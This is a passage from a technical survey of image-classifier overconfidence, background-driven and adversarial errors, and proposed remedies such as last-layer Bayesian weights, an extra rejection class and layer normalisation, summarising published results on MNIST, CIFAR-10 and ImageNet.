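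The clipped inputs matter more for the objection because they are valid images. Multiplying by 8.1 and then clipping turns every value above 0.12 into 1, so about 88% of the values end up at the maximum and the rest form darker specks. Clipping also moves the input off the straight line in the theorem, so the theorem can't explain why confidence stays high. The last column of the table shows separately, by experiment, that these networks can be very confident about meaningless images within the normal brightness range.

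High confidence also occurs with real photographs. Hein and colleagues' MNIST network had an average confidence of only 0.49 on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, but its confidence was much higher for some of them. The *Supplement to “Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions”* shows one photograph that the network labelled a "2" with 99.60% confidence. On one of the real test digits, the same network's confidence was just 37.58%.

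### Evidence that confidence usually falls

Those averages suggest that classifiers are not typically very confident about unfamiliar images. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) argues that predictions usually drift towards one constant answer as images become less familiar. This constant is close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. A digit classifier would give each digit a probability near its share of the training set, or about 0.1.

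They found this pattern across eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers. To see why, they rotated test images or added noise to them, then tracked the signal through networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A layer's weights respond strongly to a limited set of feature patterns, which the training images tend to produce. Unfamiliar images fit these patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends largely on the network's built-in offsets, which are close to the constant answer.

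This is consistent with Theorem 3.1, because the two results concern different changes to the input. Scaling an input up without limit eventually makes its signal grow at every layer that still responds to it. Rotating a digit or replacing a photograph with a sketch doesn't brighten the image this way, so the weaker match to the weights can have the larger effect.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two differently. They limit their claim about runaway outputs to networks that predict unbounded numbers, partly because softmax probabilities can't exceed 1. But a probability can be overconfident without exceeding 1, and Theorem 3.1 is about softmax classifiers.

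Kang and colleagues' result is also a tendency with exceptions, and they report that adversarial inputs don't follow it. Hein and colleagues give an example of how a deliberate search can defeat it. They let an algorithm change each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to raise confidence, and the average confidence of all four networks reached 1.000 to three decimal places. The MNIST network's average on the unaltered noise had been 0.46.

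### Treating the last layer's weights as uncertain

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. It changes only the last layer, replacing the single set of trained weights with a bell-shaped distribution centred on them. The distribution is narrower in directions where moving the weights worsens the fit to the training data more sharply. This method is called the Laplace approximation.

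For two classes, let $\varphi$ be the features that enter the last layer, $\mu$ the average weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance, which describes how much the weights vary together. The score that determines confidence becomes approximately

$$z = \frac{\mu^\top \varphi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, \varphi^\top \Sigma\, \varphi}}$$

The numerator is the ordinary score, and the denominator grows with the uncertainty about that score. Far from the data, both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so their ratio approaches a constant and confidence levels off below 1.

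In the earlier example, suppose the lead of 1.5 points has a standard deviation of 1. Confidence then starts at 0.78 instead of 0.82. It rises to 0.89 when the input is scaled by 3 and 0.91 when it is scaled by 5, but never exceeds 0.92. This limit depends on the assumed standard deviation. It falls to 0.69 with a standard deviation of 3, but with 0.2 it is above 0.9999, which is too high to prevent overconfidence.

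Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied random noise by 2,000 and gave it to networks with ten or more classes, a case their proof doesn't cover. Ordinary networks averaged at least 98% confidence, with or without temperature scaling. Treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain reduced the average to 17.4% on CIFAR-10, 27.5% on SVHN and 5.9% on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, the average was still 99.9% with this method, but treating every layer's weights as uncertain reduced it to 55.6%. The last-layer result on MNIST conflicts with the paper's statement that all the Bayesian methods perform well on such noise.

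In a test with only two digit classes, the method lowered confidence on noise multiplied by 100 from 100% to 67.5%, but it also lowered confidence on real digits from 99.9% to 79.4%. A wider prior distribution for the weights makes the network less confident on all inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width using real images and random noise, so someone still has to supply an example of unfamiliar input.

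Hoffmann and Klein use the same remedy for their brain scans. They trained on scans from 2005 to 2008, tested on scans from 2016 onwards, and report substantially better long-term predictions than with fixed weights. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the later test sets contain only 103 observations.

Even when the last-layer method works, confidence far from the training data approaches a constant rather than falling to equal probabilities for all classes. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) attribute this to the variance of the score growing with the square of $\alpha$, which means the standard deviation grows only as fast as the score. They add a random function with mean zero whose variance grows with the cube of $\alpha$. The standard deviation then grows faster than the score,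 and the class probabilities become equal in the limit.

If the added variance in the two-class example is $\alpha^3$, scaling the input by 5 gives a confidence of 0.72 and scaling it by 100 gives 0.56. The added variance doesn't change the average score, so the network keeps its accuracy. It is also designed to be negligible near the training data, which limits how much it can help with unfamiliar images in the normal brightness range. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply it to the network's internal features.

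### Adding a class for everything else

A more direct idea is to give the classifier an eleventh class for images that are not digits. With an ordinary linear score, the new class is just one more competitor, and far from the data it wins only in some directions. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, give it a score built from squared features:

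$$z_{\text{none}} = \sum_j w_j\, \varphi_j^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

The extra class's score grows with the square of the features, while the other scores grow only in proportion to them. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in Theorem 3.1, the extra class provably has the highest score far enough out in almost every direction. Unusually large features now count as evidence against all ten digits, which is information that softmax normally discards.

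The extra class may take the lead only when $\alpha$ is large. For example, if the leading digit scores $1.5\alpha$ and the extra class scores $0.01\alpha^2$, the extra class overtakes it only when $\alpha$ passes 150. Rashid and colleagues therefore also train the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous photographs, so it can learn to recognise unfamiliar images that are not far from the training data.

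Their results let us compare the two ingredients. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that each method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The far-away inputs are noise multiplied by 10,000, or noise moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. The last two columns are averages over six sets of inputs on an ordinary scale, including real images and noise.

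| Method | MNIST, scaled noise | MNIST, random direction | MNIST, ordinary scale | CIFAR-10, ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100.0 | 99.9 | 10.9 | 51.1 |
| Density of features | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.7 | 38.0 |
| Extra class, linear score | 0.0 | 99.9 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Extra class, squared score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 |

The squared score makes a large difference for far-away noise, as the proof predicts. On the ordinary scale it does no better than the linear score, so most of the improvement over the standard network there probably comes from the extra photographs.

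The density method shows even more clearly that the two problems are separate. It models where the features of training images lie and rejects inputs whose features fall in sparse areas. It rejects all the far-away noise, but on MNIST at the ordinary scale it accepts more than four times as many unfamiliar inputs as the standard network.

*PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond to changes, restates a related theorem that a density fitted to ReLU features falls to zero as almost any input grows. The paper uses this density as the amount of evidence behind a prediction, so the evidence disappears far from the data, much as the scores of a radial-basis network do. Like the other proofs, the theorem's proof concerns the limit and doesn't determine what happens to an unfamiliar letter or photograph.

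### Does the problem affect transformers?

Many recent vision models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They often use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the theorem about straight pieces doesn't strictly cover them. But GELU alone doesn't stop the scores from growing. Although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side, Rocha and colleagues found that in 14 of 15 small trained networks, the units combined to make the scores grow without limit on both sides.

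Layer normalisation makes a bigger difference. It takes the features computed for one input, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the features by ten leaves the result almost unchanged. Rashid and colleagues note that scores computed after this step remain bounded, which rules out confidence arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation keeps the scores bounded on the training set but doesn't guarantee this for other inputs.

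Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide networks that predict numbers. They prove that if such a network has at least one layer normalisation anywhere and trains to convergence, its expected output has a finite bound over all possible inputs. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The guarantee depends on the training process as well as the architecture, because other weights could fit the same data perfectly and still allow arbitrarily large outputs.

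*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) shows that normalisation inside a transformer's blocks does not bound the output, because skip connections can carry large values around the normalisation. Normalising the final features does bound the output. The paper's experiments fit curves rather than classify images, but the argument about the bound also applies to class scores computed from normalised features.

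*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that trained GPT-2 models became overconfident when normalisation was removed. The average difference between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Certain units in the original model work together with the normalisation to adjust confidence, and they lost much of their effect without it. These results come from ordinary text, so they are only weak evidence about images far from the training data.

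Normalisation can also remove the effect of brightness. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) found in *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* that vision transformers did much worse on images with increased contrast. The model adds a fixed signal to each patch to mark its position, and that signal doesn't grow when the pixel values do. Normalising before adding this signal makes the model insensitive to the overall scale. A scaled image then gets about the same confidence as the original, so the argument in Theorem 3.1 no longer applies, but any overconfidence about the original remains.

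Confidence can be very high even when the scores are bounded, since a lead of 7 points over each of nine other classes already gives 0.99. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) describes a vision transformer that remained confident after an image's patches were shuffled. It still assigned 84.1% of the shuffled images to their original classes, although people would do little better than guess. The figure fell to 32.9% when the shuffled pieces no longer lined up with the model's own patches. The model had evidently relied far more on the contents of individual patches, which shuffling left intact, than on their arrangement.

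## How can changing only the background overturn a correct answer?

Because a classifier calculates its scores from every pixel, marks on the background can change its answer even if they never touch the digit.

In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) kept the middle of each image fixed and let an algorithm choose changes to the outer pixels, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The accuracy of a small MNIST network fell from 99.19% to 0.08%. A similar network for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 fell from 95.17% to 59.26%.

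They also tested larger photographs on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A second network drew a box around the object in each of nine photographs, and the algorithm changed only pixels outside the box. The average probability of the right class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and that class dropped out of the network's top ten guesses for all nine photographs. The network labeled a triceratops a "coral reef" and a great white shark a "parachute", although the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals.

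The test used only nine photographs, and Inception v3 had already misclassified one of them, a kite, so it overturned only eight correct answers. The boxes marking the objects were also rough, so some of the altered pixels belonged to the objects. MNIST and CIFAR-10 had no boxes, so a fixed central area was treated as the object. The test could therefore alter the ends of a wide digit if they reached outside that area, but not the black space inside a central loop.

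### Larger and more precise tests

Li and Chen (2020), in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, ran a larger test on ImageNet photographs that three networks had classified correctly. They changed only the area outside ImageNet's object boxes, with a perturbation budget of only 0.05. These changes overturned 90.1% of Inception v3's answers, and 93.8% and 94.7% of the answers from the other two networks. The search took five to twelve times as many attempts as a search over the whole image, so it was harder to cause an error by changing only the background.

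Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, compared the effects of changing object and background pixels. They traced the objects in 500 CIFAR-10 images and checked the outlines by eye instead of relying on rough boxes. Changing one well-chosen background pixel caused an error in 6% to 18% of images, depending on the network, compared with 12% to 42% for one object pixel. With five pixels, the ranges were 21% to 48% for the background and 41% to 79% for the object. A single object pixel therefore tends to matter more, but the background usually has many pixels to change.

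A strong, visible change to a small part of the background can also overturn a correct answer. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) put a patch covering about 2% of the image in the corner of photographs, away from the main object. Patches with ordinary pixel values changed Inception v3's original answer in 78.9% of trials. In 28.3% of trials, the model assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to the class the patch was designed to produce.

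### Training on altered backgrounds

An obvious remedy is to train on images with altered backgrounds. Rothberg and colleagues trained three networks for each dataset: one on ordinary images, one on images altered everywhere and one on images altered only in the outer pixels. They compared the networks by their loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the right class. A loss of 0.23 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.79, and a loss of 2.96 to one of 0.05.

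| Dataset and training images | Loss on ordinary images | Loss with outer pixels changed | Loss with whole image changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.041 | 61.80 | 68.19 |
| MNIST, changed everywhere | 0.058 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, outer pixels changed | 0.040 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.214 | 2.96 | 54.00 |
| CIFAR-10, changed everywhere | 0.405 | 0.52 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, outer pixels changed | 0.211 | 0.23 | 45.37 |

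Training on images with altered outer pixels reduced the loss on such images to 0.23 for both datasets. It also reduced the loss on ordinary images, by 4% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10, whereas training on images altered everywhere increased it by 40% and 89%. The 4% and 2% improvements each come from one network, so they could be due to chance. Losses don't convert directly into accuracies, so the table doesn't show how many wrong answers became right.

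On CIFAR-10, the training protected only the outer pixels. When the algorithm could change the whole image, the loss was 45.37, only 16% lower than for the ordinary network. On MNIST, the same training also protected the centre.

### Weights that never receive a learning signal

One reason a digit classifier can be so sensitive to its background is that training may leave some of its weights untouched. Consider an always-black pixel, one that is black in every training image. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit has its own weight for every pixel and starts by calculating

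$$h = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$$

where $x_j$ is the brightness of pixel $j$. Training changes each weight according to its effect on the loss $L$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\, x_j$$

For an always-black pixel, $x_j$ is 0 in every training image, so the right side is always 0. The weight keeps its random starting value however long training continues. This does no harm while the pixel stays black, because the weight is multiplied by 0. But if the pixel brightens to 0.3, the unit's sum changes by $0.3\,w_j$, an amount that training did not adjust.

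Many small effects of this kind can add up. A common method draws the starting weights with a spread of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels, which gives 1/28, or about 0.036, for MNIST. Suppose that there are 300 always-black pixels and every leftover weight is either +0.036 or −0.036. If each pixel changes by 0.3 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, all the effects point the same way:

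$$300 \times 0.3 \times 0.036 \approx 3.2$$

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{300} \times 0.3 \times 0.036 \approx 0.19$$

The matched change is about 17 times as effective, even though both change every pixel by the same amount. This is why a chosen pattern of specks on a form can cause harm when equally faint random specks do not. For comparison, a stroke of 100 white pixels typically gives an untrained unit a sum of about 0.36.

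A valid image can't produce a shift of 3.2, because a black pixel can only get brighter. Brightening only the roughly 150 pixels with positive weights shifts the unit by about 1.6, which is still large. The count of 300 always-black pixels is also only an illustration. The real count may be lower, because among 60,000 images a stray stroke probably reaches many of the outer positions at least once. With 100 always-black pixels, the matched shift would be about 1.1 and the random shift about 0.11.

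Many programs subtract the average brightness from each image before training, so black is no longer 0. The always-black pixels then share some other constant value, and their weights all receive the same updates. Training can shift these weights, but the random differences between them remain, so a pattern that brightens only some of these pixels can still change the classifier's output. In a Bayesian neural network, a weight that the training data doesn't affect keeps its prior distribution.

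Rothberg and colleagues tested convolutional networks, whose first layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Strokes in the middle therefore train the weights that also process the corners. But these networks also have a fully connected layer, with separate weights for features from different positions. If a corner is black in every training image, its features never vary, so the argument about leftover weights applies in this layer. Leftover weights are a plausible cause of the collapse on MNIST, but Rothberg and colleagues didn't measure how much of the collapse these weights explain. Their retraining fits this explanation, since altered images give the outer positions a learning signal.

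### Proofs for a simple network

Shifting one hidden unit doesn't necessarily change the network's answer. A pattern matched to one unit's leftover weights is close to random for the other units, whose leftover weights have different signs. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that a single pattern can still flip the output under certain conditions.

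They study a network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and two classes:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

The sign of $N(x)$ determines the class. Training changes only the first-layer weights $w_i$, which start random with a spread of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each $u_i$ stays fixed at $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$, so a given hidden unit always pushes $N(x)$ towards the same class when it is on.

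The main assumption is that the training data lie in a linear subspace of the input space, which leaves $\ell$ perpendicular directions in which the data have no component. Always-black pixels are the simplest example, and 300 of them give $\ell = 300$. If two pixels always have equal brightness, brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount moves the image in another such direction. Training doesn't change the weights in any of these directions, for the same reason it doesn't change the weight of an always-black pixel.

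Theorem 4.1 concerns the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the input moves. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are on, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data almost certainly has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{\ell}{2d}}$$

This is about 0.31 when 300 of the 784 pixels are always black and half the units are on. The output is therefore sensitive to changes unlike any in the training data. But a large gradient at one point doesn't prove that the answer will flip, because hidden units can switch on or off as the input changes.

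Theorem 5.1 proves that it can flip. For an input $x_0$ in the same flat region as the training data, let $k'$ be the number of units that are on and push towards the other class. With high probability, a perpendicular change $z$ reverses the answer and has a length of at most

$$\lVert z \rVert \le 8\sqrt{2}\; |N(x_0)| \;\frac{m}{k'}\, \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

The change combines the leftover weights of all the units. It strengthens units that support the other class without strengthening those that support the current class. The same pattern works for every input in the flat region, but its size depends on the input and its sign on the current class.

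The theorem doesn't apply to a realistic MNIST network, because it also requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$. With 300 always-black pixels out of 784, the network can have at most two hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe this requirement as a technical limitation of their proof. The bound on the size of the change is also loose. For a network with two hidden units, one of them active and pushing towards the other class, the bound is about 37 times the output score, while the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one is only 28. The pattern may also need to make some pixels darker than black.

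The theorem implies that if the shares of perpendicular directions and helpful units stay fixed as images get larger, the required change grows only in proportion to the output score. For the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes, that score grows very slowly with $d$, while the length of a typical image grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The change therefore becomes small relative to the image.

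This also suggests how to reduce the problem. If the starting weights have a spread of $\beta$, Theorem 6.1 limits the perpendicular part of the gradient to

$$\beta\, \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{m}}$$

In the example with 300 always-black pixels, the limit is about 0.62 for the usual starting weights and 0.062 for weights a tenth as large. Training can still enlarge the useful weights, but not the leftover ones.

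Weight decay reduces leftover weights during training. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and the learning signal rebuilds only the useful ones. After $T$ steps with step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, a leftover weight is $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ times its original size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, about 37% remains after 10,000 steps and 1% after 46,000. The matched shift of 3.2 would fall to about 1.2 after 10,000 steps.

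Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, after reducing the MNIST images to 32 directions of variation so that the assumption held exactly. Smaller starting weights made the network's answers harder to change with either perpendicular or unrestricted changes to the image. They made almost no difference when the changes stayed within the 32 directions that the training images used. The remedy therefore helps with the untrained directions but not with errors that come from what the network has learned.

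### Backgrounds that predict the class

Always-black pixels can't explain the results on colour photographs, where every pixel position is likely to vary. Photographs vary much less in some directions than in others. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 directions account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each. But the remaining directions still provide some learning signal, and the theorems require directions that provide none.

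In photographs, the background often predicts the class. Fish tend to appear in front of water and insects in front of leaves. Training a network only to give the right label doesn't penalize it for using this information.

To measure the effect, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built ImageNet-9 in *Noise or Signal* (2020). This test groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and fish, and separates the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained only on the backgrounds classified about 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

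Xiao and colleagues then pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Pasting can itself confuse a network, so they compared two sets of composites, one with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class and one with backgrounds from a random class. One ImageNet-trained network got 96.2% of the original photographs right, 82.3% of the same-class composites and 76.3% of the random-class composites. The 6-point drop between the two sets of composites comes from removing the link between background and class.

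This drop in accuracy ranged from 6 to 14 points across five ImageNet-trained networks and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes. Training on finer classes reduced the drop by only 2.3 points, though having to distinguish many similar kinds of animal might force a network to rely on the animal itself. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the rest of the difference between the two groups.

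Choosing the worst background for each object causes far more errors than choosing one at random. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network output the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background caused this error for 52% of the objects that were not insects. The 87.5% is a worst-case figure because an object counts as misread if just one background in a large collection causes the error, so it doesn't predict how often errors would occur in ordinary use.

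Backgrounds also help networks get answers right. On about 35% of the test images, a network trained on the original photographs needed the background to classify the image correctly. Training on random backgrounds removed much of this dependence. It raised accuracy by 17.3 points on objects with random backgrounds and by 22.3 points on objects whose backgrounds consistently came from one particular wrong class. But it lowered accuracy on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

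### A gap in the data or a misleading pattern?

The link between insects and leaves is a misleading pattern that appears in many training examples and usually leads to the right answer. This differs from an always-black pixel, which is a gap in the training data because no training image shows what should happen when the pixel brightens.

The network gets a dog on an insect's leaf wrong because of what it learned about leaves, whereas it learned nothing about the always-black pixel. The combination of dog and leaf is so rare that the image as a whole is out-of-distribution, and one could call that a gap in coverage too, but the network has learned from plenty of dogs and plenty of leaves.

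The distinction affects how useful more data would be. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on sets from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9. Accuracy improved on every test, but the accuracy gap between images with same-class backgrounds and images with random backgrounds barely changed. More photographs from the same source repeat the same pattern, so training on them does little to reduce the network's reliance on it. For an always-black pixel, however, more images of the same kind can help if one of them has a stroke there. In both cases, the uncertainty is epistemic in the broad sense.

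Testing the same background on networks trained separately on the same data is another way to tell whether an error comes from leftover random weights or from a misleading pattern in the data. A background matched to one network's leftover weights should act like noise in a network that started from different random weights, but a misleading pattern in the data should affect all the networks.

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) provides evidence of such a shared weakness. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest way of pairing them. On new photographs, classifiers from the other half averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one. These averages cover the 14 classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when Li pasted objects back onto their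 own backgrounds, so damage from pasting is unlikely to explain the difference.

Most of the drop came from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, accuracy still fell, but the result was too uncertain to meet Li's standard for a shared weakness. Compared with a plain grey background, the first half of the classifiers' accuracy on aeroplanes fell by 51 points on buildings, 37 on the sea and 30 on snow, but only 6 on sky and 4 on clouds. This pattern fits a learned association between aeroplanes and the sky better than it fits clutter, which could make an outline harder to find against buildings but would not readily explain the large drops on the sea and snow.

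### Do newer models still depend on the background?

Newer models get more of the ImageNet-9 composites right, but the gap remains. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of 6.0 and 5.3 points for two sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. Both gaps are close to the best result from 2020.

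The paper's two-stage design reduces the gap to 2.4 points. The first stage looks at the whole image and selects the parts that seem to belong to the object, and the second classifies the image from those parts alone. The design is only slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs, scoring 97.5% on the original ImageNet-9 images compared with 98.1% for the smaller DINOv2 model. The background can still influence the first stage's selection, which may partly explain the remaining gap.

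Training on many more images doesn't remove the dependence on backgrounds either. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained three image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features, on about 92 million captioned images. They then trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features, using the original ImageNet-9 photographs. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points. The simple classifiers may account for part of this drop, because they learned from photographs in which backgrounds and classes were linked.

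In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on a finer scale of similarity. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled in the holes and inserted other objects, ranging from close relatives of the original to unrelated things. A bird might replace another bird or a television, for example. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower with the least similar replacements than with the most similar. It also fell in CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, so learning from language didn't prevent the decline.

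Six representative models correctly identified the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time, even with 1,000 classes to choose from. About a quarter of their wrong guesses were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

Bersch and colleagues found this steady decline when they measured similarity using the weights of trained classifiers, but distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves. The effect of a growing mismatch also depended on the background, with natural scenes mostly reducing accuracy and scenes with buildings or other signs of people more often increasing it.

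Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one vision transformer to see where the errors arose. In some cases, many of the image patches still indicated the right object, but the model's final answer didn't reflect that evidence. Using the patches to re-rank the model's predictions raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method. But in most of the extra errors on mismatched backgrounds, there was little sign of the right object in any patch.

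Backgrounds can help some models that answer in text and hurt others. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares how well two such models name an object in its full scene and with the scene masked out. Masking the scene raised LLaVA's accuracy from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

Backgrounds can also change how confident a model is. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested two versions of CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, on pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water. They measured confidence by the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. With only two classes, this ranks images in the same order as softmax confidence. Swapping the background behind the same bird changed the margin, so a large margin can partly reflect how well the bird matches its background.

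This matters when a system rejects low-confidence images. Sahoo and colleagues set a threshold to accept about 80% of the bird pictures and compared four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The lowest acceptance rate among the groups was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Using the highest raw score instead of the margin reduced this gap to 4 to 6 points, because the raw score keeps the overall level that softmax discards. It also increased the error rate among accepted pictures by about 2 points.

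On a second dataset, which shows 60 kinds of object in six settings such as grass or water, using the raw score raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one of the CLIP models, it also didn't make acceptance any more even.

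## Do adversarial errors come from missing data?

An adversarial error on a readable digit is epistemic in the broad sense. Researchers dispute whether it is also epistemic in the narrower sense, meaning that more images from the same source would remove it. More images would remove many ordinary mistakes, such as those on unusual handwriting. They might not remove adversarial errors if the network has learned a pattern that further images would only confirm, such as the association between aeroplanes and the sky.

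Since 2013 researchers have proposed several explanations of these errors, which differ on what extra data would do.

### Rare pockets or many small effects

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. On MNIST, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel cut a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them still got the right label.

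"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested that adversarial images lie in "pockets" so improbable that a test set almost never includes an image from one. The pockets would still be scattered so densely, like the rational numbers among the reals, that nearly every image is close to one. If so, the errors do come from missing data, but a larger training set would hardly help, because it too would almost never include such an image.

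Another of their experiments is evidence that the pockets are not accidents of one training set. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Changes just large enough to fool the first network gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the changes up to a typical size of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The two networks shared no training images, so their common weakness must come from something present in both halves or from the way such networks learn.

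Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the way they learn. An attacker can match a change to trained weights just as to the leftover weights on always-black pixels. If every pixel shifts by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, a weighted sum over $n$ pixels with an average weight size of $m$ changes by

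$$\sum_j \epsilon\,|w_j| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

The total grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

This explanation led to a fast, one-step attack. It works out whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a softmax classifier with no hidden layer got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%.

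Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the fooling images occupy broad regions rather than small pockets. As they moved a digit further in the harmful direction, the class scores changed nearly linearly and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. When the maxout network and the plain softmax classifier both misread a digit altered to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Averaging twelve maxout networks barely helped, with an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

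More data can't fix adversarial errors in a purely linear classifier, because such a classifier can't keep its scores flat around each training image and still separate the classes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this kind of limit model uncertainty. A deep network can do both, but ordinary training doesn't require it to.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested two ways of altering the training images. Adding random noise of up to 0.25 left the maxout network's error under attack at 86% or 90%, depending on the noise. Training on images altered by the attack reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise pushes a weighted sum up about as often as down, so it rarely produces the images on which the network fails. The right extra data therefore helped a great deal against this attack, but researchers had to search for it. Even after this training, the network's average confidence on the altered digits it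 misclassified was 81%.

### Leaving the surface of natural images

Most ways of filling 784 pixels look like static. Images of handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, width and stroke thickness, so researchers picture them as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether attacks push images off this surface. They built a dataset whose surface they knew exactly. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each moved, scaled, sheared and rotated by known amounts. The point on the surface nearest to an attacked letter was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved the image nearly straight off the surface. They found the same for EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, though they could only estimate its surface from each image's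 50 nearest neighbours.

An attack can also stay on the surface. Stutz and colleagues adjusted properties such as a letter's rotation, rather than individual pixels, until the network made a mistake. For EMNIST, they adjusted the settings of a second network that had learned to generate digits. The resulting changes, such as removing the tail of an 8, made visual sense.

Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training images reduced test error and the success rate of attacks that stayed on the surface, but barely changed the success rate of ordinary attacks with a budget of 0.3. Errors on the surface are therefore epistemic even in the narrow sense, because they are ordinary mistakes that an attacker has searched for. Over this range of training-set sizes, errors off the surface are not epistemic in that sense. A budget of 0.3 is large and could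 hide small improvements, but they also measured the average size of the changes for photographs of faces and reached the same conclusion.

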